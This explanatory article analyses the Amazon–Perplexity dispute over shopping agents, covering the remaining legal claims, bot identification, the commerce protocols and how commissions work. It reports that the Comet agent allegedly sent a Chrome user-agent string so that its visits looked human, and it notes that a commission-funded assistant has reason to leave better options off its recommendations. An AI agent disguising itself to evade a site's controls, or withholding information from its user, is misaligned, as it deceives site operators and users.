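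Amazon asked the judges to reconsider on 18 August. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and that site owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong. The court denied Amazon's request on 10 September.

On 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, this time relying on contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the statement was about how Comet communicates with Amazon, the dispute could reopen the main question, because the ruling depends on how that communication was described.

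### The claims that remain

Wilson Sonsini points out that the court didn't consider the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted work. Rijo's article therefore goes too far when it summarises the ruling as leaving retailers with agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The argument that a barrier in front of a shop's pages counts as a protective measure under the Act would be new, but Amazon's account of events in August 2025 suggests why the company might make it.

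Contract law is the more obvious route. Amazon's conditions of use are an agreement with its customers, so a customer who uses a forbidden agent on the site may be breaking that agreement. Amazon could close the customer's account, but it would lose their business. Suing them would bring worse publicity than closing the account.

Enforcing the terms against the agent's operator is harder, because a company that never accepted them hasn't broken them. Amazon could argue that the operator accepted them by opening its own accounts. That argument would have been easier to make about Buy with Pro than about Comet. Amazon could also argue that the operator wrongfully encouraged customers to break their agreements, a claim called tortious interference.

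LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that copied data from people's public profiles, shows that a contract claim can succeed where an anti-hacking claim runs into trouble. hiQ won an important appeal under the anti-hacking law, but the lower court later found that its copying and its use of fake profiles had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. Perplexity could also lose on a contract claim, but its agent uses accounts that belong to customers, whereas hiQ had broken an agreement of its own.

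Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's article, points to Ticketmaster's 2007 win, on several legal theories, against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers quickly buy scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software and RMG assisted them, which is similar to what Perplexity does for shoppers.

Two other claims, trespass to chattels and trademark, look weaker. Trespass to chattels covers interference with someone's property, and courts have applied it to websites, but it usually requires some harm to the property. An agent buying one suitcase puts little more strain on a server than a person does. Trademark law mostly stops companies from confusing buyers about who makes or sells a product. Comet's users know they are buying from Amazon, and PPC Land's account of the original suit mentions no trademark claim.

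Even if Amazon wins a contract claim, it may not recover much money unless it can prove its losses. Amazon most wants a court order telling Perplexity to stay away. A company can keep evading a technical block until the next update, but it risks punishment for contempt if it violates a court order.

### How shops recognise an agent

When a browser requests a page, it sends a user-agent string, a short piece of text that gives the browser's name and version. An agent's operator can use this string to identify the agent. Amazon complained that Comet's agent sent the same string as Google Chrome, so its visits looked like those of a person using Chrome. In the letter, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising" the agent.

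Shops can also publish instructions for bots in a file called robots.txt. In November 2025 Amazon used it to tell two of OpenAI's bots to stay out, one that indexes pages for ChatGPT's web search and one that looks up live information when a user asks a question. Amazon had already done the same to the bot that gathers training material. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such instructions aren't legally binding, so they work only if a company chooses to follow them.

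If an agent doesn't identify itself, the shop has to infer what it is from technical traces and behavior, such as how fast it moves through pages. A strict filter blocks some human customers, who may shop elsewhere without complaining, but loosening it lets agents through.

A digital signature is more reliable. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with the matching public key. The shop can then be confident that a visit comes from, say, Meta's agent and not from someone else using Meta's name.

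Signatures solve the technical problem of identifying agents, but Perplexity objected to its agent being identified at all, because it holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognize its agent and block it.

Amazon has good reasons to want shopping agents to identify themselves even if it never blocks them, including tracing faulty orders and fraud. But the same identification also lets it block them. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and limit a shop's right to turn them away for doing so. Without such a rule, the operators most likely to identify their agents are those that already expect to be let in.

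Since 4 March 2026, Amazon's agreement with the merchants who sell on its site has required automated software to identify itself and follow Amazon's conditions for access. Amazon can enforce this more easily than its conditions of use for shoppers, because a merchant's livelihood may depend on keeping its account.

### What the protocols settle

An agent with a shop's permission doesn't need to use pages designed for people. Several companies have published protocols (shared technical rules) for how agents and shops exchange information, and these protocols divide up the job differently.

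| Scheme | Who is behind it | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | How an agent opens an order with a shop, gets the total with tax and delivery, and passes on a payment token |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify, Walmart, Target and other retailers | How a shop tells agents what it supports, from product search to checkout and tracking an order |
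| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | How an agent signs its requests so that a shop can recognise it |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | How an agent is registered and given a card token that works within limits the user has set |

Under both commerce protocols, the shop remains the seller. It can refuse an order, and it handles deliveries and returns. The card schemes deal mainly with fraud. They help a shop tell a customer's agent from a thief's, and they give the bank a record of what the user authorised.

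None of these schemes sets a commission. OpenAI's 4 per cent commission came from its terms for selling in ChatGPT, so Google could charge merchants nothing for selling through Gemini at the same time. Meta also plans a Personal Agent Protocol, but shops would still have to agree to pay Meta's fee, whatever the protocol standardises.

The main benefit of a protocol for an operator that wants commissions is a reliable record of the sale. When an order arrives through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the shop and OpenAI both know that it came through ChatGPT, so they don't have to rely on an affiliate link to track the customer until payment.

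Common protocols also weaken an operator's bargaining position. Once a shop has connected its catalogue in a standard way, adding a second assistant costs it little. The shop can drop an assistant that charges a 4 per cent commission and use one that charges nothing, so an operator can insist on a fee only if its assistant brings in customers that the others don't.

Most large shops seemed willing to deal with agents at first. PPC Land's article on the lawsuit cites research from September 2025 in which big British and American retailers welcomed them, with Amazon the main exception. eBay and United have since become exceptions too. Sheridan and colleagues, who advise retailers, now suggest that their clients write explicit rules on agents into their terms, improve bot detection and record every attempt to block a bot. A shop that follows this advice may want agents to get permission first,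 rather than to exclude them all.

### Amazon's stake in OpenAI

Amazon has more ways to reach terms with OpenAI than with most operators because it has invested in the company. In principle, Amazon gains when OpenAI earns more.

However, Amazon's investment in OpenAI gives it little reason to pay OpenAI a commission. If Amazon owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and paid it $2.40 on a suitcase, Amazon's share of that money would be worth at most 12 cents. Amazon would still lose at least $2.28, plus whatever it would have earned from showing the customer ads.

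Both companies can gain more easily if OpenAI supplies the technology and Amazon keeps the customer. Forrester expected the partnership to work this way, with OpenAI's models improving Amazon's own shopping assistant. It also saw a role for Shop Direct, which shows Amazon customers products from other companies' websites. Those companies send Amazon feeds of product data, including stock information that Instant Checkout had lacked. Combined with Buy for Me, Amazon's agent for purchases on other sites, the feeds could let people buy almost anything without leaving Amazon.

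That would be agentic commerce on a large scale, but with Amazon in the position OpenAI had wanted for ChatGPT. Amazon would decide which products appeared first, sell the ads and negotiate with the shops. Amazon would pay OpenAI for its models, and OpenAI could spend some of the profit on free users. Its free tier would then depend on business customers, as Anthropic's does.

The deal that opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers also makes an agreement on commissions less urgent for both sides.

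Meta has no stake to offer. Constantin points out that it and Amazon are business partners, yet that didn't prevent the block.

### The share of spending that commissions can reach

An agent may earn no commission because the shop blocks it, or because the shop lets it in but has no agreement to pay it. A complete court victory for Perplexity would solve only the first problem.

Let $b$ be the share of users' intended spending that is aimed at shops that block agents, and $d$ the share of that spending that moves to other shops when the agent can't get in. Let $a$ be the share of sales at open shops that carry a commission. The share of intended spending on which the operator can earn something is

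$$R = a\,(1 - b + b\,d)$$

Suppose that shops that block agents account for 40 per cent of the spending and that one dollar in five of that moves elsewhere, as in the earlier example, where 80 of 100 customers came back to the shop. The table shows how much free users would then have to want to spend through ChatGPT for a 4 per cent commission to match its $2 billion from ads.

| | Share that can earn a commission | Intended spending needed |
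|---|---|---|
| Every shop admits the agent and pays | 100% | $50 billion |
| Shops with 40% of spending block it, and the rest pay | 68% | $74 billion |
| The same, but only half of sales at open shops carry a fee | 34% | $147 billion |

The 40 per cent figure is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high for a group of shops that includes Amazon. In this example, the operator loses more income to open shops that don't pay than to shops that block the agent. Its income would double if every open shop paid, but would rise by less than half if every blocking shop let the agent in on the same terms.

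These amounts can also be judged against the number of shopping questions people ask. OpenAI's bots help answer about 50 million a day, according to Modern Retail (2025), which cites a working paper by OpenAI's economists. If every shop paid a 4 per cent commission, about one question in 44 would have to lead to the sale of a $120 suitcase to bring in $2 billion a year. If only 34 per cent of spending could earn a commission, one question in 15 would have to lead someone to attempt such a purchase. The number of questions has probably grown since 2025, but it includes questions from people who only want to know what running shoes cost, and one purchase may follow a dozen questions.

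Blocking also affects what an agent recommends. If the best suitcase is on a site the agent can't open, the agent may recommend the second best, or quote an old price for the first. Assistants funded by ads or subscriptions have the same gap in their information, but one funded by commissions has less reason to mention it, because a user who hears that Amazon might have something better may buy there directly, and the assistant's operator would earn nothing from the sale.

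An operator can recover some of these sales by sending the user to the shop through an affiliate link. A shop that bars agents can still accept customers who arrive this way, show them its sponsored listings, and pay the operator for the referral. This was Altman's original idea in March 2025, and it needs no court ruling or new protocol. But the shop sets the rate, decides who may join its affiliate scheme, and can end the arrangement when it likes.
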